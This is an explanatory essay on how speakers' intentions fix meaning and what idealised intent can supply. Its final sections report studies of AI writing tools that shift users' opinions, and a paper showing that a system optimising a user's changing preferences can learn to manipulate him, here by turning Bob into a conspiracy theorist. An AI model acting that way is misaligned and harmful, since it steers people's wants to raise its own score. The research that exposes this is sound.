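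This seems to support *conventionalism*, the view that the rules of a language largely determine what an utterance means. Conventionalists say that "that", when accompanied by pointing, refers to whatever the speaker is pointing at. Kent Bach, defending intentionalism, replied that Kaplan had one intention to talk about Carnap's picture and another to talk about the picture he was pointing at. Kaplan could expect his listeners to recognise only the second, because they could see his finger but not his thoughts. Grice's account is concerned with intentions that the speaker wants listeners to recognise, so it gives the same result as the convention.

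*Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference* (Smit, 2018) adds a third notion, the *public referent*, which is what the cues available at the time indicate the speaker is referring to. When the two people talk about "Jones", the cues indicate Smith, who is also the man they have in mind, so Kripke's example can't show whether the cues or the speakers' intentions matter. In Kaplan's office, the cues and the intention might pick out different things. A stranger would think Kaplan meant the picture he was pointing at, but a colleague who had seen Carnap's picture there for years might guess that the picture had been replaced.

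An assistant can face the same problem. Suppose the manager asks him to book "the trattoria on Station Road". She is thinking of the one where she ate in March, which is actually on Bridge Street, and there is a different trattoria on Station Road. If she chose it for the food, he should book Bridge Street. But she may also have chosen it because she thought it was next to the station. Her words fit only the Station Road restaurant, but he can't tell from them whether she would give up the food or the location, and she may not have decided.

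### What the rules of English leave open

Ernie Lepore and Matthew Stone argue in *Imagination and Convention* (2015) that language has more rules than Grice's followers think. On the usual Gricean explanation, a listener who hears "Can you pass the salt?" realizes that the speaker can't only be curious about the listener's abilities, and infers a request. Lepore and Stone think that English has a convention for making requests this way. One piece of evidence is that "Can you please pass the salt?" sounds normal, but "Are you able to please pass the salt?" sounds odd, although it asks about the same ability. Searle had also noticed that a literal Czech translation of such a question can sound strange as a request.

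Even so, the rules often permit several readings, and Lepore and Stone accept that the listener then has to work out which one the speaker intended. Kaplan's theory of context shows exactly where this happens. He treated the meaning of a word as a function, which he called its *character*, from features of the context to what the word contributes on that occasion. For "I", the function is simple:

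character of "I" (context *c*) = the person speaking in *c*.

When John says "I am hungry", his words are true if and only if John is hungry, whatever he is thinking about. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning and Context-Sensitivity*, a speaker who says "that" has to supply a particular object she has in mind. If she has none in mind, the function that determines what "that" refers to has no input.

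Many ordinary words need more from the speaker than "I" does:

| Words | What the rules of English fix | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| "I am hungry" | the speaker is hungry | who is speaking, which is usually obvious |
| "Mark is short" | Mark's height is below some standard | short for what, and where the line falls |
| "Anna is ready" | Anna is prepared for something | what she is ready for |
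| "There are no French girls" | some group contains no French girls | which group |
| "not too far" | the distance is below some limit | the limit, the starting point and the means of travel |

The standard for "short" varies with the conversation, as it does for "tall". Likewise, in an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a maths teacher who says there are no French girls is talking only about her class.

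Philosophers disagree about whether grammar requires a speaker to fill these gaps. Jason Stanley and Zoltán Gendler Szabó argue that words like "every" have a hidden slot for a group. In "In every restaurant, every table was taken", the second "every" covers different tables for each restaurant, as if the first part of the sentence were filling the slot. *Linguistic pragmatists* reply that listeners can restrict the group by general reasoning, without a slot in the grammar. Resolving this disagreement wouldn't settle what Chet meant by "Every beer is in the bucket", because a slot would require a group of beers without specifying which one.

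Sometimes the shared language doesn't even have a single rule to follow. Simpson (2024), in *Communication in the Face of Mismatch*, describes an experiment in which Asifa Majid asked Dutch speakers to colour in the arm on a drawing of a body. Half coloured the hand as well, and half stopped at the wrist. People also differ over whether a week begins on Sunday or Monday. If the manager asks for a report on the first day of next week, English doesn't settle which day she means. But she may always have started her weeks on Monday, in which case her habits are more definite than the shared language.

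### Water on Twin Earth

The physical world might settle what a word refers to even when neither the speaker nor anyone else can state a rule for using it. Hilary Putnam argued for this in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975). He imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a complicated chemical formula he abbreviated to XYZ. In 1750, before anyone knew the chemistry, a man on Earth, Oscar, and his double on Twin Earth could have had all the same thoughts and sensations when they said "water". Putnam held that Oscar's word nevertheless referred to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. If Oscar had travelled to Twin Earth and called the liquid there water, he would have been wrong, though he couldn't have found out.

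Other people also help determine what a speaker's words refer to. Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he thought his word "elm" referred to elms because he could rely on people who knew the difference. In *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023), Scott Soames describes Kripke's similar account of names, in which a name refers to a person because a chain of uses leads back to that person. On this account, someone who knows only that Richard Feynman was a physicist can still ask a definite question about him. Kripke extended the account to words for natural kinds.

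*Philosophers, Autistics & Three Year Olds* quotes Jerry Fodor's complaint that Twin Earth "isn't a problem; it's just a handful of intuitions". A reader who doesn't share those intuitions might say that in 1750 the word "water" covered both liquids, or that nothing had yet settled whether it did. The history of jade gives some support to the second answer. Chinese craftsmen had carved one mineral, nephrite, for thousands of years before importing large amounts of another, jadeite, from Burma. Speakers eventually counted both as jade. Joseph LaPorte argues that their earlier use of the word hadn't determined this, and that they could have excluded jadeite without making a mistake.

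Causal contact helps against Quine's doubts because it connects "rabbit" to rabbits rather than to whatever a clever translator can substitute for them. But contact with a rabbit, like pointing at one, is also contact with its undetached parts. Devitt and Kim Sterelny call this the *qua problem*. The causal chain leads back to the animal, but something else has to explain why the word applies to it as a rabbit.

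### Arthritis in the thigh

Tyler Burge extended Putnam's argument from words to thoughts in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979). In his example, a man has had arthritis for years and believes many true things about it, such as that it is painful and that older people often get it. He tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that arthritis affects only joints. The man is surprised, accepts the correction and asks what is wrong with his thigh.

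Burge then supposes that the man has the same body and history, but lives where doctors and everyone else use "arthritis" for a wider range of complaints, including his. In that community he would be right to say he has arthritis in his thigh. Burge argues that he wouldn't have beliefs about arthritis at all, since nobody there has a word for arthritis as we understand it. Burge concludes that what the man thinks depends partly on how other people use the word, a view called *social externalism*.

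Burge rejects the suggestion that the man has his own idea, covering both joints and thighs, and has attached the wrong word to it. He argues that if the man had meant that idea, he could have told the doctor that they were talking about different things. Instead, the man admits that he was wrong about arthritis. Burge doesn't apply this reasoning to every mistake. If someone thinks "orangutan" is the name of a fruit drink and says he had one for breakfast, we don't conclude that he believes he drank an ape.

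The manager could be in the patient's position. Suppose she asks for a restaurant with vegetarian food, believing that vegetarians eat fish. If she used the word because a colleague told her he was vegetarian, she would want the assistant to go by its ordinary meaning and avoid a place that offers only meat and fish. But if she used it to describe a colleague who eats fish, the ordinary meaning would exclude places that would suit him. Simpson reports a distinction by Alexander Sandgren that fits the second case. Sandgren thinks that the meaning of public words has to stay the same when people misuse them, but that the content of a belief has to include the believer's own mistakes, because that content explains what the person does.

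On an externalist view, a request can therefore be more definite than the speaker could have made it herself. This works best where there is something to discover, such as the chemistry of a liquid, or someone to consult, such as a doctor. "Not too far" has no hidden nature to discover. The manager would accept a doctor's correction about arthritis, but she wouldn't let a geographer tell her how far she had meant. Similarly, an expert on beer couldn't tell Tim whether Chet had included the can in the fridge.

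### What a speaker can be held to

A different approach starts from what speakers publicly commit themselves to. Frank Vlach defined speaker meaning in terms of commitment in *Speaker's meaning* (1980). He conceded that the strongest objection to his definition was that he hadn't said what commitment is, but he thought some such notion was probably indispensable.

Bart Geurts (2019), as summarised by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats a commitment as a relation between two people and a proposition. When Barney promises Betty that he will do the dishes, he commits himself to her to act consistently with the proposition that he will do them. If she accepts, she is entitled to rely on it, and she takes on a commitment too, so she won't wash them herself. People can commit themselves without realising it. This explains the station announcer, a problem case for Grice. He may not care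 whether anyone believes him, but passengers can still hold him to the departure time.

Commitments can also differ from intentions, as they did when Clark accepted the wrong tea. If the manager wants the dinner at seven but types "8" by mistake, her message entitles the assistant to book for eight.

However, a listener has to know what the words mean before he can tell what the speaker is committed to, so gaps in the language leave the commitment unclear too. The manager who wrote "not too far" can't complain about a ten-minute walk, and the assistant couldn't defend a two-hour journey. But if the assistant chooses somewhere twenty-five minutes away by tram, each of them may have a reasonable case.

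Courts have to decide such cases anyway. In 1960, Judge Henry Friendly heard a dispute between a Swiss company and the New York exporter that had sold it frozen chicken. The heavier birds were stewing hens. The buyer insisted that "chicken" meant young birds fit for frying, while the exporter had understood it to include any chicken of the right weight and grade. Evidence from dictionaries, the poultry trade and government regulations did not clearly favour the buyer. Friendly held that the buyer had to show that the contract used the word in the narrower sense, and he ruled against it because it had not done so.

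That decision settled who had to bear the loss without finding that the two companies had ever meant the same thing. An office could similarly require anyone who leaves a detail open to accept any reasonable choice. The assistant could then book the restaurant on the tram line knowing the manager would have no right to complain, but he might still suspect she would have ruled it out if she had thought about the journey.

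## Can the intent a speaker would have had replace the one they lacked?

The assistant could ask himself what the manager would have said if he had reached her before her flight. She never decided whether twenty-five minutes on the tram is too far, but she might have if he had asked, and he could act on the intent she would then have had. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several versions of this approach, which differ mainly in how much the imagined speaker differs from the real one. In the mildest version, she is the same person answering one question. Other versions use *idealised intent*, which is what she would intend if she were better informed or had thought for longer.

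### Asking someone who isn't there

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is in it. You know it is in box B, so handing him box A would do what he said without helping him. A Fred who knew where the diamond was would ask for box B, and he is so much like the actual Fred that we simply say, "Fred wants box B."

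Fred already wanted whichever box held the diamond, so his imagined answer reveals that purpose. Irvin's *Authors, Intentions and Literary Meaning* (2006) gives a similar example about words. A writer who uses "cauliflower" to mean broccoli is disposed to say "green" if asked what colour cauliflower is. She has that disposition even if nobody ever asks.

The manager's answer about the tram would be different, because she would be making up her mind as she gave it. Even if the assistant could predict that answer with certainty, it isn't what she meant when she wrote to him. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related point about contracts. Suppose a man would have sold you a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. If he finds out on Tuesday, you can't make him sell it to you for $100 on Wednesday on the grounds that he would have agreed on Monday.

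The assistant has a better reason to rely on his prediction, since the manager asked him to choose a restaurant for her. What she would have said is a good guide to that choice, even though it isn't part of what she meant.

### What a well-informed reader would suppose

Literary critics often interpret works whose authors they can't question. According to *hypothetical intentionalism*, which the philosopher Jerrold Levinson defends, a work means whatever a suitable audience would most reasonably suppose its author to have intended. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Art and Interpretation* explains that this audience knows the public facts about the author but doesn't rely on private evidence such as a diary. If two hypotheses are equally well supported, the audience chooses the one that makes the work artistically better.

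Levinson applied the idea to the painter Barnett Newman's remark that "aesthetics is for artists as ornithology is for the birds". In American slang, something "for the birds" is worthless. Levinson told the philosopher Hans Maes that he had always assumed Newman intended the pun, but that people should read the line that way even if Newman hadn't.

Noël Carroll objects that it would be odd to keep a hypothesis after the author's diary has shown it to be false. Levinson replies that the hypothesis determines what the *work* means, which can differ from what its author meant. Irvin reports the further objection that intentions the author never had can't have caused anything in the work, so it is hard to see how they could explain its features. In *Examining Hypothetical Intentionalism*, Song (2025) defends Levinson against the charge of excluding evidence arbitrarily, but thinks Levinson's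 view has trouble explaining what is true in a story.

Dr Watson's war wound is one such difficulty, because Arthur Conan Doyle put it in Watson's arm in one Sherlock Holmes story and in his leg in another. A defender of Levinson can say that the ideal reader takes Watson to have a wound in one place or the other, without supposing Doyle had settled which. The best hypothesis about an author can therefore leave a detail open. The same may be true of the manager, since the most reasonable hypothesis about her message is that she hadn't thought about trams.

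Levinson's restriction to public evidence also suits poems better than requests. If the assistant had seen a note on the manager's desk saying "fifteen minutes at most", it would be absurd to ignore the note because it was private. And if he used Levinson's tie-breaker, choosing whichever reading led to the better dinner, he would be deciding what was good for her.

### An adviser who knows everything

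Some philosophers define a person's good in terms of what an ideal adviser would want for them. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for you is what a fully informed and rational version of you would want your actual self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A Lonnie who knew this would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids.

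Railton's adviser considers what to want for the actual person. This avoids the mistake of concluding, for example, that an uninformed traveller shouldn't buy a guidebook because a fully informed one would have no use for it.

David Sobel argued in 1994 that nobody could become informed enough to do the adviser's job. For some people, part of what it is like to be Amish is never having known another way of life. An adviser who remembers several other lives can't experience that. She could forget each life before trying the next and recover all the memories at the end, but she would still have to compare the lives from a point of view that belonged to none of them. Sobel also worried that she might regard her actual self's limited life much as we would regard our own after severe brain damage, and want it to end.

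Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that people's characters affect what they can appreciate. A timid person and a bold one would learn different things from a year at sea, so no single adviser could take in everything about both lives. If we changed the adviser enough to overcome this, she might be so different that the original person would have no reason to accept her advice.

Railton was explaining what is good for people, not what they mean. A waiter who brings Lonnie water instead of milk may be doing him a favour, but he hasn't brought what Lonnie ordered.

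### Extrapolated wishes and predicted approval

Yudkowsky wanted to give a superintelligent AI a goal without requiring its programmers to write down what is good. He proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we ...", which he called humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would act on the extrapolated wishes that people shared, and leave options open for people to decide later where those wishes diverged.

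Three quantities measure how far such a prediction can be trusted:

- *Spread* is how unpredictable a wish is. For example, there might be a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow.
- *Muddle* is how much your wishes conflict. You might refuse a banana if you had one and complain if you didn't.
- *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to you as you are now.

Yudkowsky suggested that as spread and distance grow, an AI should first become reluctant to promote what people's future selves want, and only later stop listening to their warnings. If our distant descendants would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill our lives with it, but it may be a good reason not to destroy any. He was unsure whether to build this rule in from the start.

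Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, made a more modest proposal in 2014. An *approval-directed agent* predicts how highly a particular person would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the one with the highest expected rating. It doesn't need a description of everything that person values.

Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and taking a detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh's ratings should instead reflect how good or bad each outcome would be. If he rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.995 and a collapse 0, the detour has the higher expected rating, 0.995 compared with 0.99. An assistant should likewise predict both whether the manager would probably say yes and how much she would mind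 a mistake.

In a later post, *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano notes that a formal version would have to define what it means for someone to consider an action good "upon reflection". A person might reach different conclusions after reflecting for five minutes or five years, alone or with friends.

### Would she have said yes or no?

All these proposals assume there is a fact about what someone would say, want or approve of in a situation that never arises. Quine doubted that any coherent theory of statements about such situations was possible. Rieger quotes Quine's example of the composers Bizet, who was French, and Verdi, who was Italian. If they had been compatriots, would Bizet have been Italian, or would Verdi have been French? Nothing seems to favour either answer.

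Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis disagreed about these cases. Both held that we should judge what would have happened by considering situations that differ as little as possible from the actual one. Suppose the manager would have accepted the tram if the assistant had caught her after lunch, but refused if he had caught her on her way into a meeting. He never asked, and the two possibilities are equally close to what happened.

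On Lewis's theory, "She would have said yes" is true only if she says yes in all the closest situations. She doesn't, so it is false, and so is "She would have said no". Stalnaker held that the statement concerns a single closest situation, but that nothing may determine which one that is. He counted a statement as true if it comes out true whichever of the closest situations we select. If we assume that she would have given one answer or the other, the theories compare as follows:

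| Statement | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| If he had asked, she would have said yes | false | neither true nor false |
| If he had asked, she would have said no | false | neither true nor false |
| At least one of those two statements is true of her | false | unsettled which, but one holds on every selection |
| If he had asked, she would have said yes or no | true | true |

The third row concerns a principle called *conditional excluded middle*. If *A* > *C* means "if *A* had happened, *C* would have happened", the principle is

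(*A* > *C*) or (*A* > not-*C*).

Stalnaker accepted and Lewis rejected conditional excluded middle, the principle that either the speaker would have said yes or she would have said no. Williamson (1988), in *Bivalence and subjunctive conditionals*, sides with Lewis, because denying that she would have said yes is different from asserting that she would have said no. This lets him hold that every statement about what she would have said is either true or false.

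The assistant can't work out what to book from either theory, and on both he would be wrong to tell the manager, "You would have said yes." Even if one of the two answers were true without anything else in the world making it true, he would have no way of discovering which. If she accepts the tram in most of the situations he can imagine, he has good reason to expect that she won't mind it. If he books it for that reason, he is relying on what is probable and has not found an intent.

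### Three restaurants

One might hope that a more careful procedure would remove the uncertainty. Instead of catching the manager between meetings, the assistant could imagine her sitting down with all the facts. Suppose he has found three restaurants:

| Restaurant | Food (out of 10) | Journey | Price per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trattoria | 9 | 30 minutes | £35 |
| Bistro | 8 | 10 minutes | £40 |
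| Curry house | 7 | 20 minutes | £30 |

The manager cares about food, journey and price, but has never decided how much each matters. When she compares two restaurants, she prefers the one that is better on two of the three. So she prefers the trattoria to the bistro for its food and price, the bistro to the curry house for its food and journey, and the curry house to the trattoria for its journey and price.

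Now the assistant imagines showing her two restaurants, letting her think for as long as she likes, and then comparing her favourite with the third.

| Shown first | She keeps | Shown last | Her final choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trattoria and bistro | trattoria | curry house | curry house |
| Bistro and curry house | bistro | trattoria | trattoria |
| Curry house and trattoria | curry house | bistro | bistro |

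She chooses whichever restaurant he shows her last. She knows the same facts each time and makes no mistake about them, and the three orders are equally fair. The example is invented, but the gambling experiments suggest that real preferences can also depend on how someone asks.

A defender of idealisation could reply that a thoughtful person would notice that her preferences are circular and correct them. Perhaps she would, but she could make them consistent in more than one way. She could put food first and choose the trattoria, put the journey first and choose the bistro, or put price first and choose the curry house. Showing her all three at once doesn't settle the choice, because each is best in one respect.

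### Choosing the idealisation

The assistant could choose among these procedures himself, but he would then be deciding what should matter most to her. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, argues that the problem is general. He considers the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of them would value. That view needs a way to tell a good idealisation from a bad one, and he argues that the facts alone don't provide it.

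Carlsmith imagines a novel that turns altruists into egoists without any falsehoods or errors of logic. Should your idealised self have read it? You might consider it brainwashing before you read it, but afterwards you would say that it had opened your eyes. If there were an independent truth about what you should value, we could check which reaction was correct, but on the view he is examining, the idealised self's values are supposed to supply that truth.

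Giving the idealised person full information is the most attractive proposal, because it corrects errors like Fred's. But full information doesn't settle conflicts between things a person wants for their own sake. The manager in the example already knows every price and journey time.

We could instead consult the person's own views about how to reflect, but Carlsmith points out that people may be torn about that too. It is also unclear why those views should overrule the person's other desires, or why those views couldn't be mistaken.

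Asking which procedure the *idealised* person would choose is circular. It also sets too low a standard, because a procedure that brainwashed someone could easily leave them grateful for it. We could add more checks, such as having ten copies of the person spend a thousand years examining each step, but ten copies and a thousand years seem like arbitrary limits.

Carlsmith concludes that when we decide which imagined selves to listen to, we are partly creating our values, not just discovering them. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might be like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self. Likewise, the manager could hear that she would have chosen the curry house after a week's reflection and still say that she wants the trattoria.

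This argument is strongest when a person's values are still in conflict. It gives no reason to doubt that Fred wants box B, since every plausible way of improving his knowledge would lead him to choose it.

### What the assistant can still rely on

Carlsmith allows that his possible selves might disagree about a lot and still agree that he shouldn't spend his life eating bricks. An assistant can look for similar agreement. Suppose the assistant has also found a steakhouse with worse food than the other three, a longer journey and higher prices. The manager would reject it no matter what order he showed her the restaurants in, so he can safely rule it out.

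He can't wait for agreement on everything, though. If he hasn't chosen one of the three remaining restaurants by the booking deadline, the team will have no dinner, and the manager has clearly decided that they should have one. He also has to judge which idealisations are reasonable enough to count. It is easy to rule out one that leads to eating bricks, but harder to judge one that merely assumes she would care more about her budget if she thought about it.

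She could also choose the procedure herself. If she has told him to pick the shortest journey whenever he is in doubt, he should book the bistro. But then he is following a rule she actually decided on, and he no longer needs to imagine what she would have intended. If she has given him no rule, he has to guess which one she would have chosen, and her choice could also depend on how he asked.

He could also stay close to the actual person. Yudkowsky thinks that someone helping a friend shouldn't go beyond what the friend would readily agree to. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friend should accept that. Christiano prefers to ask what someone would say after a few hours at a desk in normal conditions, because very long reflection might change their priorities, for example by convincing them that they were living in a simulation.

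Small idealisations are easier to predict, and the manager can check them when she lands. They also avoid advisers like the one Carlsmith imagines, a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to build a world the actual Carlsmith can't understand. But the result can still depend on the order in which the manager compares the three restaurants, since she could make all the comparisons in a couple of minutes.

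How much the assistant gains from imagining her answer depends on which kind of detail she left open:

| Kind of detail | Example | What she would have said | What he can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpressed | her limit of forty pounds a head | "Forty pounds" | follow a decision she had already made |
| Indifferent | two equally good places on one street | "Either" | pick one |
| Unformed | sharing dishes or ordering separately | "Sharing", however he asked | treat it as her wish, though she hadn't formed it |
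| Path-dependent | the trattoria, the bistro or the curry house | it depends on the order | rule out the steakhouse |

An intent she would have had can usefully stand in for one she lacked only when it concerns an unformed detail. To find out whether the tram ride is such a detail, the assistant can imagine raising it with her in several ways, such as before and after mentioning a restaurant next door to the office. If he expects the same answer every time, he can reasonably act on it. If he doesn't, he can still book the trattoria, but he should tell her that the choice was his and how late she can cancel.

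## What happens when an AI helps users form their intentions?

When the manager lands, her assistant no longer has to imagine her answers, because he can show her the three menus and let her make up her mind as she reads. Many AI systems now work similarly. They produce a draft, a picture or a list of options, and the user discovers what she wants by reacting to it. But if the user had no view beforehand, she has nothing to check the result against, and it is hard to say whether the system helped her decide or decided for her.

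### Designing for people who haven't decided

Ram and colleagues reviewed 198 papers on interactive AI systems for open-ended tasks such as writing, coding and design. A paper about a system doesn't reveal what its users were thinking, so Ram and colleagues recorded what each design assumes about the details that users leave out. Different assumptions lead to different behaviour:

| What the design assumes | What the system typically does | Example |
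|---|---|---|
| Any reasonable choice will do | Fills in a default that the user can change | Sonora adds a sound the user asks for and picks its volume and position |
| The user has an answer but hasn't given it | Proposes an interpretation for the user to confirm or correct | DiLogics asks for confirmation when it is uncertain which action to take on a web page |
| The user has no answer yet | Offers candidates and builds on those the user keeps | PersonaFlow simulates experts who comment on a research idea |

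The last row covers both unformed and path-dependent details. A design can also rest on a wrong assumption about its users. Someone who leaves Sonora's volume alone may like it or may not have noticed that there was a choice.

Whatever assumptions they are built on, these systems tend to show people something and wait for a reaction, and they seldom record who contributed what. One exception is CoExploreDS, a design tool that marks whether the user or the system wrote each part of a plan. Without such a record, users can come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea, which Ram and colleagues call an *induced* intent.

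Almost none of the systems distinguish a tentative preference from a commitment. If the manager typed "maybe somewhere Italian?", most would act on it as they would on "Book somewhere Italian". Ram and colleagues suggest that a system could show a preview in the first case and make the booking in the second.

### Training a model to draw out what people want

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind most chatbots, can learn to ask questions when a request is vague, but asking helps only if the user has an answer. *DISCOVERLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who wants a personal essay with a "unique tone" but can't say which tone. She finds one draft too emotional and the next too distant. She realises only after several more attempts that she wants an essay that is emotionally restrained but still revealing.

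Their training method uses another language model to play a user like her. At each turn *t*, the simulated user has an *intent state* *I*ₜ, the set of requirements she has discovered so far. This set can grow but never shrink:

*I*₀ ⊆ *I*₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *I*_T.

Behind it is a tree of requirements that runs from general to specific. "Includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet", which branches into "includes a cat" and "is set indoors". She can discover a requirement only after she has discovered the one above it, and only if the model's reply asks about it directly or contains something that satisfies it. She can't request anything she hasn't discovered. The model earns one point for each new requirement:

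reward = (size of *I*ₜ₊₁ − size of *I*ₜ) − penalty for a long reply.

The penalty never exceeds one point. A conversation about a poem might go like this:

| What the model does | What the user now knows she wants | Points before any penalty |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | an animal | |
| Writes a poem about a dog | a pet | 1 |
| Asks "What type of pet?" | a pet | 0 |
| Offers a cat, a rabbit or a parrot | a cat | 1 |

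The open question doesn't help because she doesn't yet know that she wants a cat. Asking "Would you like a cat?" would have worked. Near misses can also help. After she has seen enough unsuitable pets, the requirement moves to an "emerging" stage, where she can only hint at it, and later she discovers it fully.

To build the trees, Kim and colleagues started with finished stories, articles and drawings. A language model listed the features of each one, made the list gradually more abstract, and arranged the results in a tree. The researchers then trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, on simulated conversations that scored well. The table compares the best trained version of each model with the best alternative. The alternatives were the original model, the original model with instructions to help users explore, and, for Llama, a version that other researchers had trained to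 collaborate by asking for clarification. Each score is the percentage of requirements that simulated users discovered within five turns, excluding requirements that they discovered with every model or with none.

| Task | Llama, best alternative | Llama, trained | Qwen, best alternative | Qwen, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 38.2 | 42.4 | 39.0 | 45.2 |
| Technical writing | 49.1 | 49.0 | 41.3 | 48.2 |
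| Drawing | 45.6 | 51.6 | 47.0 | 48.9 |

The gains are modest but fairly consistent. Even after training, the final pieces met only about a third of the most specific requirements. Telling Llama to help users explore lowered its drawing score from 45.6 to 40.0, because it mostly asked questions the simulated users couldn't answer. This drop reflects the simulator's design more than people's behavior, since the simulator doesn't let users make up an answer on the spot. The manager, by contrast, might well reply "Italian" to a question she had never considered.

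Kim and colleagues also asked 75 people to write a story, poem or essay with one of three versions of Qwen. Of those who used the trained model, 84% rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original and 72% for the version with instructions. If the groups were equal in size, the gap between 84% and 80% is one person, so the comments are more informative than the ratings. Some people thought the trained model had "anticipated" what they were thinking. Others found its options overwhelming, and one complained that it had removed an idea entirely when asked to adjust it.

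### Discovery or construction?

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they simulate the discovery of intents, not their construction. Everything a simulated user ends up wanting was in her tree from the start, so a model can help or fail to help her discover what she was already disposed to like, but it can't give her new preferences. Her missing details are all unformed, and none is path-dependent. Good scores in the simulator are therefore no evidence that a model would avoid steering someone whose preferences really were open.

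They also acknowledge that simulated users never withdraw an intent. To see whether this was realistic, they read all 75 conversations with real people and found a genuine reversal in only four. That supports the assumption for short writing tasks, which took about fifteen minutes on average. But it doesn't show whether the writers discovered their preferences or acquired them from the model, because people can stick to either kind for fifteen minutes.

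Longer projects give people more opportunity to change direction. *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (Wittig, Mailach and colleagues, 2026) studied computer science students who spent four months building a web application with help from GPT-4, a model several generations behind today's. Before each conversation, students had to state their intention, such as generating code or finding a bug. The researchers read 135 of the conversations and judged that only 38.5% kept to the stated intention in every message.

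Many of the mismatches came right after the model's first reply, and the mismatched messages were most often questions about the programming language. These students may have moved on to a new task, because people who have just received code often need to understand it. The interface didn't let them change their stated intention without starting a new conversation.

But in about a quarter of the conversations, even the student's first message didn't match the label they had chosen. The mismatch rate was 37% for conversations labelled as code generation and 11% for those labelled as debugging. The model can't have influenced these first messages, as it hadn't yet replied. Wittig and colleagues suggest that beginners struggle to decide in advance what they want from a conversation. That would explain why debugging labels matched more often, since a student with a broken program has a definite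 problem. Some students may also have chosen a label carelessly, or had a question that fitted two labels. Either way, a statement of intent made before the work starts is an unreliable standard for judging whether an AI later led someone away from their original intention.

### Suggestions that set the topic

Researchers have measured an AI's influence more directly by giving people writing tools with a deliberate slant. In an early experiment, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a tool whose suggestions for continuing their sentences favoured one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that these people were twice as likely as those who wrote without AI to produce a paragraph agreeing with the favoured side. They were also more likely to say afterwards that they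 held that view.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, re-analysed 1,291 of those writing sessions to find out how this happens. When people saw at least one suggestion on a topic, such as loneliness, the odds that their essay mentioned it were about four times as high. For example, a topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays would appear in about 50%. The odds that people wrote about the topic in their own words, not just in suggestions they accepted, were 1.65 times as high.

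Part of this link could come from users influencing the suggestions, since the tool based them on what people had already typed. Someone who began by writing about loneliness would see more suggestions about it. The comparison between groups is better evidence of the tool's influence. People with the critical tool wrote more about addiction and bullying, while people with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Those who wrote unaided covered a broader range of topics than either group.

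Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people who had just used a similar tool, replaying each person's session and pausing to ask what they had been thinking. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media, but accepted suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another said the tool hadn't influenced them because they had rejected some of its suggestions. These writers felt in control because they could refuse any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the tool suggested.

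Later experiments extended the finding to other issues. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) tested 2,582 people and found that the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards had moved towards the AI's position. The topics included the death penalty and standardised testing, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which covered the study's journal publication in March 2026. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions had a stronger effect than giving people ready-made arguments to read.

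Many people already have a view on the death penalty, so for them the tool changed an existing opinion. Choosing which points to put in an essay is more like choosing a restaurant, because most of the writers had probably not decided on their points before they started writing, and the tool supplied some before they had finished thinking.

### Scoring well by changing what someone wants

The experimenters gave those tools a slant on purpose. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, show that a system can learn to change people even if nobody intends it to. As in inverse reinforcement learning, they represent what a person wants by a reward function, but they let it change over time. If the person's state of mind at step *t* is *θ*ₜ and the system takes action *a*ₜ, a natural goal is to make the total

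*R*_θ₀(*a*₀) + *R*_θ₁(*a*₁) + *R*_θ₂(*a*₂) + …

as high as possible, so that at each moment the person judges the system by what he wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues argue that systems that recommend videos or posts do roughly this when they learn to maximise clicks over time.

In one paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them, and gives the first one a score of −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he gives each later one +100.

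| Step | Who is judging | Score for showing a conspiracy theory | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bob as he was | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | Bob after the change | +100 | 0 |
| 3 | Bob after the change | +100 | 100 |
| 4 | Bob after the change | +100 | 200 |

Leaving Bob alone scores 0 throughout, so a system that looks at least three steps ahead scores highest by changing him. It doesn't need to deceive him, and he will be satisfied with the result.

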